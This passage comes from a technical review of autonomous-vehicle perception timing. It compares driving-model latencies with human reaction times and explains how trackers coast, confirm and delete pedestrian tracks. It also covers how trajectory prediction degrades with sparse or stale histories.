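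(16 × 15.6 GB + 17 × 22.9 GB) / 5,600 GB/s ≈ 0.114 s
```

Reading the parameters alone exceeds the 100-millisecond budget. Parsa and colleagues put the minimum total, including sensing, the remaining computation and issuing the command to the car, at 132 to 164 milliseconds before any network delay. The figure depends on how much of the work the car does itself. They expect faster memory to bring the minimum below 100 milliseconds in 2027. The minimum applies only to this way of running the model. Storing the parameters at half the precision would roughly halve the reading time, and a model that produces the whole path at once would avoid most of it.

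Other designs are already faster. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a driving model that takes 74 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU and 83 on a real vehicle. It is this fast partly because it doesn't generate a written explanation, which takes about 4.5 seconds for 166 tokens. The models ORION and MindDrive took 521 and 443 milliseconds before optimization, according to *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026).

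A system's laboratory timing may be a poor guide to its timing in the car. Huang and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 took 959 milliseconds in the laboratory and 1,337 on their vehicle, with the same GPU model and the same inputs. The median rose to 2,014 milliseconds with the vehicle's sensors running, and to 4,531 when display tools also ran on the computer. The project ruled out another model, WAM-Flow, because it missed the 1.2-second deadline by 7 milliseconds.

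### A fast loop and a slow loop

A slow model can be used outside the immediate control of the car. Parsa and colleagues allow 300 milliseconds for a "deliberative" loop that improves the plan, provided that a "reactive" loop on board can still respond within 100 milliseconds. *AutoMoT* (2026) similarly splits a single model into a reasoning part, which updates less often, and an action part, which reuses the stored results to produce new paths. Running both parts takes 117 milliseconds, and running the action part alone takes 37.

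The 37 milliseconds cover only the fast part, which relies on reasoning that may come from an older image. A recent path can therefore depend on some outdated judgments. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) suggests running its model, which takes 1.1 seconds per decision, about once a second above a faster controller. Just before each new plan arrives, the images behind the current one would be about two seconds old. In that time, a car at 40 mph travels more than 35 metres.

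The safety of the split therefore depends on which loop can detect the pedestrian. If the fast loop detects people and can brake for them, the slow model's delay mostly affects comfort and route choice. If only the slow model recognizes a person in an unusual posture or costume, its full delay adds to the stopping distance, because the fast controller keeps following the old path in the meantime.

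General-purpose AI models are even slower. In *DrivingBench*, the median time from a model's previous action to its next motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. During that time, the Corolla kept moving until it had no command left to carry out.

### What companies disclose

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its own driving model, reports a latency of 99 milliseconds on a workstation-class GPU, just under the 100 milliseconds it calls the typical real-time requirement. It also describes drives on city streets without human intervention. Li and colleagues measured about 704 milliseconds for the same model. The sevenfold gap probably reflects different settings and different amounts of optimization, but it is large enough to be a reason to check exactly what each test ran.

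Baidu publishes Apollo's code, so outsiders can time it, although Baidu's commercial robotaxis may run different software. Sony Honda Mobility and Honda have disclosed the 296-millisecond latency of their production computer. Waymo does not appear to publish a latency for its driving loop. It does report a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its remote-assistance staff in the United States. Those staff can advise the car, but the car drives itself in the meantime, so this delay does not measure how quickly the car brakes for a pedestrian.

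The table compares the main measurements. None of them comes from a Waymo, Tesla, Mobileye or Zoox vehicle.

| System and source | Typical delay | Slow cycles | Hardware | Clock runs from … to … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5, *COLA* | 74 ms (mean) | 203 ms (worst) | Laboratory computer, two GPUs, simulated traffic | Lidar data to control command |
| Autoware.Universe, He and Shi | 522 ms (mean) | 1,037 ms (99th percentile) | Computer of a full-size test vehicle | Sensor data after capture to driving decision |
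| Honda computer, Saito and colleagues | 296 ms (mean) | budget of 350 ms | Production vehicle computer | Camera shutter to planner output |
| Alpamayo-R1, *Alpamayo-R1* | 99 ms | not given | Workstation-class GPU | Model input to planned path |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Li and colleagues | 717 ms, or 151 ms optimized | not given | Workstation-class GPU | Model input to planned path |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Huang and colleagues | 2,014 ms (median) | 4,531 ms (median with display tools) | Test vehicle, sensors running | Model input to planned path |
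| AUGUstus, *AUGUstus* | 83 ms | not given | Real vehicle | Model input to planned path |
| Alpamayo, Parsa and colleagues | 132–164 ms (calculated minimum) | not included | 2025 data-centre GPU | Sensing to vehicle command, without network delay |

The times of 74 milliseconds for Apollo and 522 milliseconds for Autoware exclude the wait for the next frame, and the figures for the large models mostly cover only one network's running time. The total for a complete system must also include the time the sensors, safety checks and brakes take.

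### Comparison with human drivers

Even the slower driving computers react faster than a person. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), in *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, give 600 to 700 milliseconds as a typical reaction time for a human driver and measured 277 milliseconds for the software of a student-built racing system. Elite racing drivers take about 330 milliseconds just to press a button in response to a visual signal, and other people take about 370.

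Human reaction times and computer processing times cover different intervals. A reaction test starts when the signal appears and ends when the person moves. Most computer timings start once a sensor has recorded the pedestrian, and many stop when the planner has finished. Lin and colleagues cite figures that include later stages of a human response, with a typical driver taking 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator, 1.64 seconds to begin steering and 2.2 seconds to reach maximum braking.

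A fairer comparison with human drivers would add 0.1 seconds to Autoware's 0.52-second average for waiting and capture, 0.1 for confirming the detection in a second frame and 0.05 for the brakes (all illustrative values). The car would then begin to brake after about 0.8 seconds, slightly before the typical driver has lifted a foot from the accelerator. In its slowest 1% of cycles it would need at least 1.3 seconds, which is later than the driver's first movement but well before the driver brakes fully.

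People also prepare for what they expect, so an alert driver needs 600 milliseconds to react and a surprised one needs 850. Amaritei and colleagues warn that equating human reaction time with computing delay may be inadequate, because people and machines process information so differently. An experienced driver may only need to correct an existing mental picture of the road. Someone taking over a car without that picture can need six to eight seconds, while a computer can respond to an unfamiliar scene within a few hundred milliseconds.

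The comparison also assumes that the computer detects the pedestrian in the first frame. If Autoware's detector missed the pedestrian in the first five frames, at ten frames per second, the system's average time would rise from about 0.8 to 1.3 seconds, and its slowest times would be 1.8 seconds or more.

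## What happens to a tracked object when its detections stop?

If detections stop after a detector has found a pedestrian several times, the tracker can maintain the track by extrapolating the pedestrian's motion, which is called coasting. Coasting works well for a few frames, but the estimate gets worse with time, and most trackers eventually delete the track.

### One cycle of a tracker

Many trackers work much like AB3DMOT, which Weng, Wang and colleagues presented as a simple baseline in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019). It is still used, for example in *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a driverless racing dataset.

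For each new lidar frame, AB3DMOT first extrapolates every track to the present using a constant-velocity model, which assumes that each object keeps its last estimated speed and direction. For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, the predicted position moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

The tracker then matches the extrapolated tracks to the new detections. For each pair of track and detection, it calculates how much the two boxes overlap or how far apart their centres are. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, finds the set of pairs with the greatest total overlap or the smallest total distance. AB3DMOT rejects pairs that are too far apart, with a limit of one metre for pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives.

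Next, a Kalman filter updates each matched track. The filter stores estimates of the object's position and velocity, along with the uncertainty of each. It averages the extrapolated and detected positions, giving more weight to the more certain one. Suppose the extrapolated position of a pedestrian is 2.0 metres from the kerb, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.4 metres, and the detected position is 2.3 metres from the kerb, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. The weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the detection counts four times as much and the new estimate is 2.24 metres. Because the pedestrian got farther than expected, the filter also raises its estimate of their speed.

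Finally, AB3DMOT starts tracks for detections that match no existing track, and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

The car's own motion can cause errors in the extrapolation. AB3DMOT does not correct for it, so when the car turns sharply, every parked vehicle appears to move sideways. In *A2RL Vmax*, fast turns broke tracks into pieces, probably because the Kalman filter could not follow such quick changes. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids errors from the car's own motion by storing positions in fixed world coordinates, but the car then needs an accurate estimate of its own position.

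### Confirmation and deletion rules

A new track usually starts as tentative, as in MathWorks' *multiObjectTracker*, and becomes confirmed once enough detections have matched it. AB3DMOT requires matches in three frames, which takes 0.2 or 0.3 seconds at ten frames per second, depending on whether the first detection counts as a match.

In *GNN3DMOT* (2020), a single miss before confirmation resets the count to zero. A more forgiving rule accepts M detections in any N consecutive frames. The choice matters most for people who are hard to detect. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 70% of frames, at random, a rule of three in a row confirms the track within five frames in 55% of cases. A rule of three in five does so in 84%. (Real misses tend to cluster, so the actual percentages would differ.)

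Trackers often delete a track after a set number of consecutive misses. AB3DMOT keeps an unmatched track for two frames, and Wang and colleagues put the typical limit at fewer than five. The rule is still used, for example in *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026).

Other trackers score each track, so that a well-established track is kept longer than a new one. The baseline in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced Waymo's public dataset, uses a score from 0 to 3. A match adds the detector's confidence, and a miss subtracts 0.3. A track at the maximum takes ten misses to reach zero, or one second at ten frames per second, while a new track with a score of 0.6 takes two. In *3D Multi-Object Tracking with Semi-Supervised GRU-Kalman Filter* (2024), confidence decays exponentially rather than by a fixed amount.

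The documentation for the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* gives a default limit of one second, the same limit that erased vehicles' histories in Pham and colleagues' simulated lane change. While no detection arrives, Autoware also lowers its estimate of the probability that the object exists. In August 2025, Autoware's developers slowed this decline to reduce lost tracks, according to a code change reproduced on a page from the code-analysis service CodeScene (2026). The probability now halves every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.3, so after one second without a detection it has fallen to 25% of its earlier value rather than 10%.

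### How uncertainty grows during coasting

After t seconds without a detection, the variance of the position error in one direction (the square of the typical error) is roughly:

```
variance = σp² + σv²·t² + q·t³/3
```

Here σp and σv are the position and velocity errors at the last update. A constant velocity error produces a position error proportional to time, which gives σv²·t². The last term covers changes in the pedestrian's motion after the last detection, treated as a stream of small random changes in velocity with strength q. A change that happened s seconds ago has shifted the pedestrian's position by an amount proportional to s, so its contribution to the variance is proportional to q·s². Adding up these contributions from 0 to t gives q·t³/3. The formula assumes that the initial position and velocity errors are uncorrelated, but a full Kalman filter does not need this assumption.

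Suppose σp is 0.2 metres, σv is 0.5 metres per second and q is 1 m²/s³. With that value of q, a pedestrian's velocity typically drifts by 1 metre per second over one second, which is plausible for someone who might stop or turn.

| Time without a detection | From last position (m²) | From velocity error (m²) | From changes in motion (m²) | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.2 m |
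| 0.5 s | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.8 m |
| 2.0 s | 0.04 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.9 m |

A gap of 0.2 seconds barely adds to the error. After one second, the 95% interval for the pedestrian's position extends about 1.6 metres either way, so they could be on the kerb or in the lane. After two seconds, changes in the pedestrian's motion account for 72% of the variance. A more accurate detector would have done little to reduce that part, because the changes happened after its last report.

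The growing error also makes it harder to match the track when the pedestrian reappears. If the errors are the same in both directions along the ground, a returning pedestrian will be more than a metre from the extrapolated position in 3% of cases after half a second, 45% after one second and 87% after two. A tracker with AB3DMOT's one-metre limit would treat such a detection as a new person, even if it had kept the old track. Autoware's tracker also uses a distance measured relative to the uncertainty, so its search area can widen as the track coasts. In a crowd, however, a wider area is more likely to include somebody else.

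Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave seven trackers the same detections from recordings made by a robot moving among pedestrians on a university campus. A tracker succeeded only if it kept reporting the right person, with the same identity and roughly the right position, throughout a gap in detections. For one-second gaps, the best tracker, SimpleTrack, succeeded in 45% of cases, and the researchers' own tracker, PedRefTrack, in 37%. The other five succeeded in less than 1%, partly because of rules that stop them from reporting a coasting track for that long.

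Longer lifetimes alone would probably not fix this. A version of PedRefTrack that received each person's true identity and movement succeeded in 87% of one-second gaps, which suggests that predicting how people walk is the main difficulty. People near a robot pass close by and often change direction, so success rates may be higher on roads. SimpleTrack also typically processed only about two frames per second on the robot-sized computer used for the test, so it would have added nearly half a second of delay.

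### What the car loses when the tracker deletes a track

The error grows gradually while a track coasts, but the tracker deletes the track as soon as it reaches a time limit. Suppose a tracker runs at ten frames per second, coasts a track for up to one second and confirms a new one at the third detection. If a van blocks the view of a pedestrian for 0.9 seconds, the tracker can match the first new detection to the old track and keep its past positions. If the van blocks the view for 1.1 seconds, the tracker has already deleted the old track. The planner then receives no confirmed track of the pedestrian until the third new detection, 0.2 seconds after the pedestrian reappears. A car at 40 mph covers 3.6 metres in that time.

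Even then, the new track gives little information about where the pedestrian is going. AB3DMOT starts every new track with a velocity of zero. A tracker could instead fit a line through the three new detections, but if each has a random error of 0.2 metres, the estimated velocity has a typical error of 1.4 metres per second, which is as large as walking speed. Six detections over half a second would reduce the error to about 0.5 metres per second.

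Some detectors estimate velocity directly by combining several lidar sweeps. *nuScenes* (2019) reports that one detector's average velocity error fell from 1.21 metres per second with a single sweep to 0.30 with ten, which cover half a second. Combining sweeps helps less with a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, because the earlier sweeps do not show the pedestrian.

The prediction module also has to start again. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the reported type of a nearby car changed to "motorcycle" for half a second. AB3DMOT started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the car's track. The new track had less than half a second of history, too little for the prediction software they used, so the vehicle had no predicted path for a car within view of its sensors.

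An object type that keeps changing can therefore be as harmful as a missed detection. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian but its software kept changing the pedestrian's assigned type. They propose a language for stating requirements over time, such as that an object must have the correct type in at least four of five frames.

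Wang and colleagues found that nearly all identity switches, in which the same object gets a new identity, happen because the tracker ends a track too soon. On Waymo's validation data, a widely used tracker called CenterPoint made 2,891 identity switches for vehicles, of which 2,890 came from ending a track too soon and one came from confusing two vehicles.

### The cost of keeping tracks longer

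Keeping tracks longer and confirming them sooner could reduce the problems caused by early deletion, but both changes increase the number of false tracks. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road behind a van and then gets into the van. A coasting track would continue into the lane, and the car might brake even though nobody is there. According to Zhang and colleagues, a false object generally has to persist for several frames before it causes needless braking, so a strict confirmation rule filters out many false objects.

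Weng and colleagues measured this trade-off for cars in KITTI, which has ten frames per second. The counts below are total errors over all frames.

| Frames to confirm | Frames kept without a match | False objects | Missed objects | Broken tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 797 | 693 | 21 |
| 3 | 2 | 365 | 788 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 278 | 988 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 380 | 964 | 43 |
| 3 | 3 | 503 | 775 | 13 |

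Weng and colleagues chose to keep each track for two frames after its detections stop, the setting with the best accuracy score. Keeping tracks for three frames recovered 13 missed objects but added 138 false ones. The score weights missed and false objects equally, at any distance. For a pedestrian directly ahead, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so the setting with the best score may not be the safest.

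A tracker can avoid the trade-off by keeping a coasting track in memory without reporting it to the rest of the system. Wang and colleagues' tracker never deletes a track, but reports it only in frames with a matching detection. This reduced vehicle identity switches from 2,891 to 114. In one example, the tracker restored a vehicle's old identity after 13 frames (1.3 seconds) without a detection. In a separate test, keeping tracks for 50 frames rather than two reduced mismatches about twentyfold.

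Mismatches fell about 25-fold for vehicles but less than fourfold for pedestrians, compared with an otherwise similar tracker that deletes tracks after two frames. Waymo's recordings last only 20 seconds, so they cannot show what happens when a car stores old tracks for an hour.

Hidden tracks don't help the planner while detections are missing. The ordinary tracker missed 33.5% of vehicles, and the one that never deletes tracks missed 33.4%. The planner gets the pedestrian's history back only when the pedestrian reappears, which may be after the car should have started to brake.

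Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados found the same difference between keeping a person's identity and reporting their position. Fast-Poly kept reporting a correct position through only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but recovered the person's identity after 79% of them. PedRefTrack has separate time limits for reporting a track and for keeping it. It reports a coasting track for between 0.5 and 2 seconds, and for longer if its recent predictions have been accurate. It can then keep the track without reporting it, for up to 2.5 seconds if the person was moving and up to 5 if they were standing still.

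### When one sensor's data arrive late

If a vehicle has several sensors, a track may continue without a gap when one sensor's detections are late. Autoware's tracker can take detections from up to 12 inputs, so camera detections can keep a track going while the lidar is late. But the track may be less accurate. In the 2019 results in *nuScenes*, a leading camera detector had an average velocity error of 1.55 metres per second, compared with 0.32 for a lidar detector, although newer camera detectors may do better.

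Late data cause larger errors if the software treats them as current. If the automated vehicle is travelling at 40 mph, a one-second-old lidar sweep shows a parked car 17.9 metres farther ahead than it now is. The software can correct for the automated vehicle's own movement if it knows when the sweep was recorded, but that doesn't correct for the movement of other vehicles. A vehicle crossing the road at 10 metres per second will be 10 metres from its position in the sweep. Fusion may then fail to combine the camera and lidar results for that vehicle, and may report it twice, in the wrong place or not at all.

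Zhang and colleagues found that a one-second lidar delay displaced objects in the fused results and led the system to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. This was a single demonstration with BEVFusion, a fusion network particularly sensitive to lidar delay. Other networks may be less affected, and earlier studies usually tested delays of less than half a second.

A tracker can reduce the problem by extrapolating each late result to the present, but this introduces the same uncertainty as coasting. The Autoware Foundation documents an option, off by default, that extrapolates tracks to the time of output. The default settings trigger a warning at a delay of 0.5 seconds and an error at 1.0 second.

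### Measuring the gaps

Overall tracking scores can obscure poor performance during long gaps. The seven trackers in Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados's test all scored between 24% and 30% on a standard measure, but their success rates in one-second gaps ranged from under 1% to 45%.

*nuScenes* introduced two measures of how long a tracker fails to report an object. Track initialization duration is the time from when an object enters the record until the tracker first reports it. Longest gap duration is the longest time the tracker then loses it. Both are averages over all objects, and if the tracker never reports an object, both measures use the object's full time in the record. The top entry in the 2019 nuScenes tracking challenge averaged 0.96 seconds for initialization and 1.38 seconds for the longest gap. One of the weaker entries averaged 4.57 and 5.93 seconds.

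At 40 mph, a car travels almost 25 metres in 1.38 seconds. But the average includes many distant objects, because annotators labelled anything with at least one lidar or radar point. It also mixes objects the tracker briefly lost with objects it never found, so a safety case would need the distribution of gaps for people near the car's path. The labels are half a second apart, so a shorter gap can fall between two labels and go uncounted.

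In one comparison, a camera-based system had the most broken tracks, but the longest gap in each track was shorter on average than for any other system, even though its detections were less accurate than those of the best lidar system. Several short breaks may be easier for a planner to handle than one gap of several seconds, provided that the tracker keeps the object's history across the breaks.

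## How well does trajectory prediction cope with sparse or stale observations?

Trajectory prediction copes well with gaps in a track if the newest position is recent and the software fills the gaps sensibly, but less well when the newest position is old. There is also less evidence on this second case, because most experiments remove points from the start or middle of a track and leave the end in place.

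### How to score a predicted path

Researchers score a prediction against the path the object actually took. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over all N predicted time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

```
ADE = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N) / N
FDE = e_N
```

Here e_i is the distance between the predicted and true positions at step i. If a prediction is off by 0.5 metres after one second, 1 metre after two and 3 metres after three, its ADE is 1.5 metres and its FDE is 3 metres.

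Many models predict several possible paths, and benchmarks often score only the one closest to the path actually taken. *Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeMo, a leading prediction model, has an average displacement error (ADE) on the Argoverse 2 dataset of 0.65 metres for the best of six paths but 1.58 metres for a single path. The planner has to act before anyone knows which path is closest, so the best-of-six score overstates the accuracy the planner can rely on.

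### Thinning out the history

Argoverse 2 contains about 250,000 urban driving scenarios from six US cities. Each lasts 11 seconds, with ten positions per second. A model normally receives the first 5 seconds and predicts the other 6.

Gadzhiev and Morochko thinned the histories in this dataset from 50 past points to 25, 10 or 5, always keeping the newest. Their model, a small recurrent neural network, takes in the points in order and outputs the whole future path. It received no map and no information about other road users. They trained ten copies of the network for each data rate, from different random starting values, and tested them on 24,984 scenarios.

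Cutting the history to five points per second raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 3.1%. The increase was 10.1% at two points per second and only 20.3% at one, which removes nine-tenths of the history. The table gives the ADE in metres for each method.

| Method | 10 per second | 5 per second | 2 per second | 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained at the same rate | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.75 |
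| Network trained at 10 per second, gaps interpolated | 3.11 | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.18 |
| Same network, last known position repeated | 3.11 | 7.44 | 14.89 | 15.12 |
| Same network, gaps not filled | 3.11 | 17.26 | 34.02 | 38.19 |
| Constant velocity | 4.40 | 4.47 | 4.71 | 5.09 |
| Constant acceleration | 10.24 | 8.05 | 6.68 | 5.98 |

The constant-velocity model takes the speed and direction from the last two points and extends them for six seconds. On straight roads, the network's error was still about 27% lower than this model's at one and two points per second, although Gadzhiev and Morochko had expected the gap to close when the data became sparse. This may be because vehicles going straight still brake for junctions and pull away from stops, and a network can learn how such manoeuvres usually go, but this explanation is untested.

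At one point per second, errors were 21.5% higher for turns and 20.3% higher for straight driving. The difference is small because the turns happen after the prediction starts, and the history leading up to many of them is nearly straight, so it gives little indication of the turn at any data rate.

The constant-acceleration model improved as the data became sparser. It estimates acceleration by dividing differences between positions by the square of the time between points. When points are 0.1 seconds apart, a 5-centimetre error in the newest position causes an acceleration error of 5 m/s², comparable to fairly hard braking. When they are a second apart, the acceleration error is only 0.05 m/s².

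For pedestrians, the constant-velocity model was more accurate than the network. Its ADE stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 metres at every data rate, while the network's was 7.6% higher at ten points per second and 24.4% higher at one. A single network handled all types of road user without receiving the type as an input, and 92% of the test scenarios involved vehicles, so it probably learned mostly how vehicles move. Constant velocity does well on average because most pedestrians keep walking, but it cannot anticipate one who stops or turns.

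These errors are large in absolute terms. Even with the full history, more than 80% of the network's predictions ended over two metres from the true position, and Gadzhiev and Morochko do not consider the model ready to use in a planner. The percentages are still useful for comparing inputs, although a better model could respond differently to missing points.

The results apply only to sparse histories, not stale ones, because the newest point was always current. The remaining points were also evenly spaced, whereas a real detector misses frames irregularly.

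### How software fills the gaps

A vehicle can hardly switch networks each time the data rate changes, so Gadzhiev and Morochko also gave sparse histories to the network they had trained on ten points per second. When they filled in the missing points by linear interpolation, which assumes straight-line motion at constant speed between known points, this network did almost as well as one trained for the sparse data, with an error 1.3% higher at two points per second and 11.5% higher at one.

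Other ways of handling the gaps gave much larger errors. At two points per second, repeating the last known position makes a moving car appear to stand still for four steps and then jump five times the normal distance. Leaving the gaps unfilled makes the car appear to drive five times as fast, because the network treats the points as 0.1 seconds apart. The same ten measured positions gave an average error of 3.5, 15 or 34 metres, depending on how the software handled the gaps. Most of the error came from misrepresenting time, and very little came from the missing positions.

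Interpolation needs a known point on each side of the gap. During a dropout there is no later point yet, so the software can only extrapolate. The good results with interpolation therefore apply only after the object has been detected again, and only if the tracker has kept the object's track.

### Can more data make predictions worse?

An earlier experiment seemed to show that sparser histories could even improve predictions. In *STEP*, a platform for comparing prediction models, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained four models on Argoverse 2 with points 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 seconds apart. Unlike Gadzhiev and Morochko's network, these models also used maps and the positions of other road users. The densest input generally gave the poorest results. With a 4.5-second history, for example, Wayformer's best-of-six ADE was 0.88 metres when points were 0.1 seconds apart and 0.83 metres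 at both wider spacings. Of the four models, only AutoBot got its best results on most measures from the densest 4.5-second history.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that dense inputs lead models to overfit, learning tiny differences in the training data that do not carry over to new scenes. But the frequency comparison used only one training run per setting. When they retrained the models on different parts of the dataset, the scores often varied enough to change which model scored best. AutoBot's results varied especially widely, while Wayformer's were fairly stable.

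With ten runs per setting, Gadzhiev and Morochko found that predictions got steadily worse as the data became sparser, though only slightly at first. Halving the data rate helped in one of the two experiments and hurt in the other, but neither suggests that it does much harm. A detector that misses half the frames should therefore cause little trouble for prediction, provided it does not miss several in a row.

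### Short histories

At any frame rate, a pedestrian has a short history if they have just been detected or if the tracker has deleted their old track. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of short histories by giving models only the last 10 of the 50 past points in Argoverse 2, or one second of history. DeMo's best-of-six ADE rose from 0.66 to 0.86 metres, or 31%, and the ADE of QCNet, another leading model, rose by 24%.

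Most of this loss came from training and testing the model on histories of different lengths. When Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model on one-second histories, the ADE was only 2 to 3% higher than with five seconds. So the last second contains nearly all the information these models need, but a model trained only on full histories uses it poorly when given nothing else. A benchmark that always supplies five seconds of history would not reveal this problem.

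The map probably helps as well. Gadzhiev and Morochko's network, which used no map, had a 16% higher error when given only the last five points, which span 0.4 seconds, even though they had trained it on histories of that length. Lanes are a good guide to where a car can go next but are less useful for predicting pedestrians, so the small losses for vehicles on mapped roads may not carry over to pedestrians.

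Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHARP* that methods relying on long histories must delay their predictions for newly detected road users until they have enough observations. RealMotion, an earlier model, processes the past in three-second windows. If a system waited to fill such a window, a car at 40 mph would travel 54 metres before it had a prediction for a pedestrian it had already detected. A simple constant-velocity prediction after two or three detections would be much more useful than an accurate one that came too late.

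### Gaps in the middle of the history

When an object disappears behind a van and the tracker later recovers its old track, the record has a gap in the middle. *Minds on the Move* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such gaps by removing 3, 5 or 8 consecutive frames from around the midpoint of three-second vehicle histories and filling them by linear interpolation. It measured the root-mean-square error of predictions five seconds ahead, which gives large errors more weight than an ordinary average.

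On HighD, a set of highway recordings, the model's error rose from 0.43 metres without a gap to 0.47, 0.92 and 1.72 metres as the gap lengthened. Three missing frames barely changed the error, while eight quadrupled it, even though the newest positions were all available. On NGSIM, another highway dataset, the error started much higher and grew less, from 2.82 to 3.51 metres. The length of gap a predictor can tolerate therefore depends on the traffic as well as the model, and a result from one dataset is weak evidence about another.

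Liao and colleagues also tested five other models on the NGSIM histories with gaps. With eight frames missing, these models' errors were 10 to 22% higher than on complete data. The error of their own model rose by 24%, the largest increase, but was still the lowest in metres. An engineer choosing a predictor should therefore compare errors on incomplete histories, because the percentage increase alone would have favoured a less accurate model.

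### When the newest point is old

*Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) directly compares stale and sparse histories, which is rare. Its model, an early transformer for pedestrians, normally predicts the next twelve positions from the past eight, spaced about 0.4 seconds apart. It was tested with up to six recent positions removed, either including the newest one or keeping it. The table gives the resulting ADE.

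| Positions removed | Age of newest position when it is also removed | ADE, newest removed | ADE, newest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | current | 0.356 m | 0.356 m |
| 1 | 0.4 s | 0.389 m | 0.373 m |
| 2 | 0.8 s | 0.429 m | 0.380 m |
| 4 | 1.6 s | 0.557 m | 0.387 m |
| 6 | 2.4 s | 0.669 m | 0.406 m |

In the last row, the model has only two positions. The error is 14% higher than with the full history if one of them is current, and 88% higher if both are old. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a prediction from data that is 2.4 seconds old has to extend 2.4 seconds further. The two old positions are also close together, which makes the speed estimate less reliable.

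The transformer had an important advantage over a system that ignores delay because each position carried a label for its place in time, which let the model allow for missing positions. If a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 metres per second, software that treats a 2.4-second-old position as current would start its prediction 3.4 metres behind the pedestrian.

For vehicles, the uncorrected error is larger. An object moving at speed v is v·τ away from its last recorded position after a delay of τ seconds:

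```
position error = v·τ = 15 m/s × 0.3 s = 4.5 m
```

If the vehicle is oncoming, it is 4.5 metres closer than the software assumes, which is about the length of a car. Even if the prediction were otherwise perfect, every predicted position would be off by that distance, so the ADE and FDE would both be 4.5 metres. By comparison, thinning the history from ten points per second to one added 0.64 metres to the ADE reported by Gadzhiev and Morochko.

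Extrapolating the object forward by v·τ removes nearly all of this error if its speed has stayed steady, but not if it has changed since the last measurement. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s starts braking at a = 6 m/s² immediately after its newest recorded position. After 0.3 seconds, the corrected position is only 0.27 metres too far along, but the assumed speed is 1.8 m/s too high. Looking a further T seconds ahead at constant velocity, the delay adds an error of:

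```
extra error = ½·a·τ² + a·τ·T
            = 0.27 m + 3.6 m ≈ 3.9 m   for T = 2 s
```

This error adds to the one that any constant-velocity prediction makes for a braking car. Most of the added error comes from the wrong speed, and that part grows with every second of the prediction.

A sparse history causes a similar error in this example, even though its newest position is correct. A model that calculates speed from the last two points averages the car's speed before and after it began to brake. This adds 0.6 metres to the error two seconds ahead when the points are 0.1 seconds apart, 1.2 metres when they are 0.2 seconds apart, and 3.1 metres when they are one second apart. Thinning the history to one point per second is therefore almost as harmful here as a 0.3-second delay. The average losses in the thinning experiments are small partly because vehicles seldom change their motion just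 before the prediction starts.

Current benchmarks also focus almost exclusively on accuracy and often ignore the time the predictor itself takes, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). A slow model can therefore rank above a fast one even if its predictions are out of date when they reach the planner. *Scriboora* (2025), a paper on predicting human body movements, proposes a measure that accounts for this delay. If a model needs 0.2 seconds to compute, it has to predict 0.2 seconds further ahead, and the score includes the extra error. The measure covers only the predictor, so a test of a whole vehicle would have to add the delays from the sensors and the detector.

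### From dropped frames to a stopped car

These experiments all start from complete records and remove points by a fixed rule, but real trackers produce messier histories. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) note that most models learn from clean, hand-checked paths, while a tracker's output contains position errors, missed detections and identity switches. Pham and colleagues came closer to real conditions by timing actual detectors, working out which frames they would drop, and testing how losing those frames affected prediction.

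They first timed Apollo and Autoware as complete detection systems. In Apollo, camera detection took 8 milliseconds on average and fusion took 4 milliseconds, compared with 116 milliseconds for lidar detection. Even at Apollo's default of ten frames per second, the lidar detector would have dropped some frames, because it could process only about 8.5 per second. Autoware's detector averaged 128 milliseconds in simulated traffic and dropped 6.8% of its frames.

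Pham and colleagues then altered recorded lidar frames from nuScenes to slow detection. They scattered extra points beside existing objects, inserted copies of objects about three metres to the side, or pushed objects closer together. They tested PointPillars, the type of detector used in Apollo, and CenterPoint, the type used in Autoware. The inserted copies slowed CenterPoint by 11.5 milliseconds on average and raised its share of dropped frames to 16.25%. PointPillars was more sensitive to scattered points, which slowed it by up to 6.2 milliseconds. Pushing objects together reduced dropped frames for both detectors.

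The dropped frames had little effect on Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model. With PointPillars, its predicted paths moved by at most 0.24 metres on average and 0.34 metres at the final point. With CenterPoint, the largest changes were 0.06 and 0.03 metres respectively, and were not statistically significant. These figures measure the difference between predictions made with and without the dropped frames, not how far either prediction was from the object's true path.

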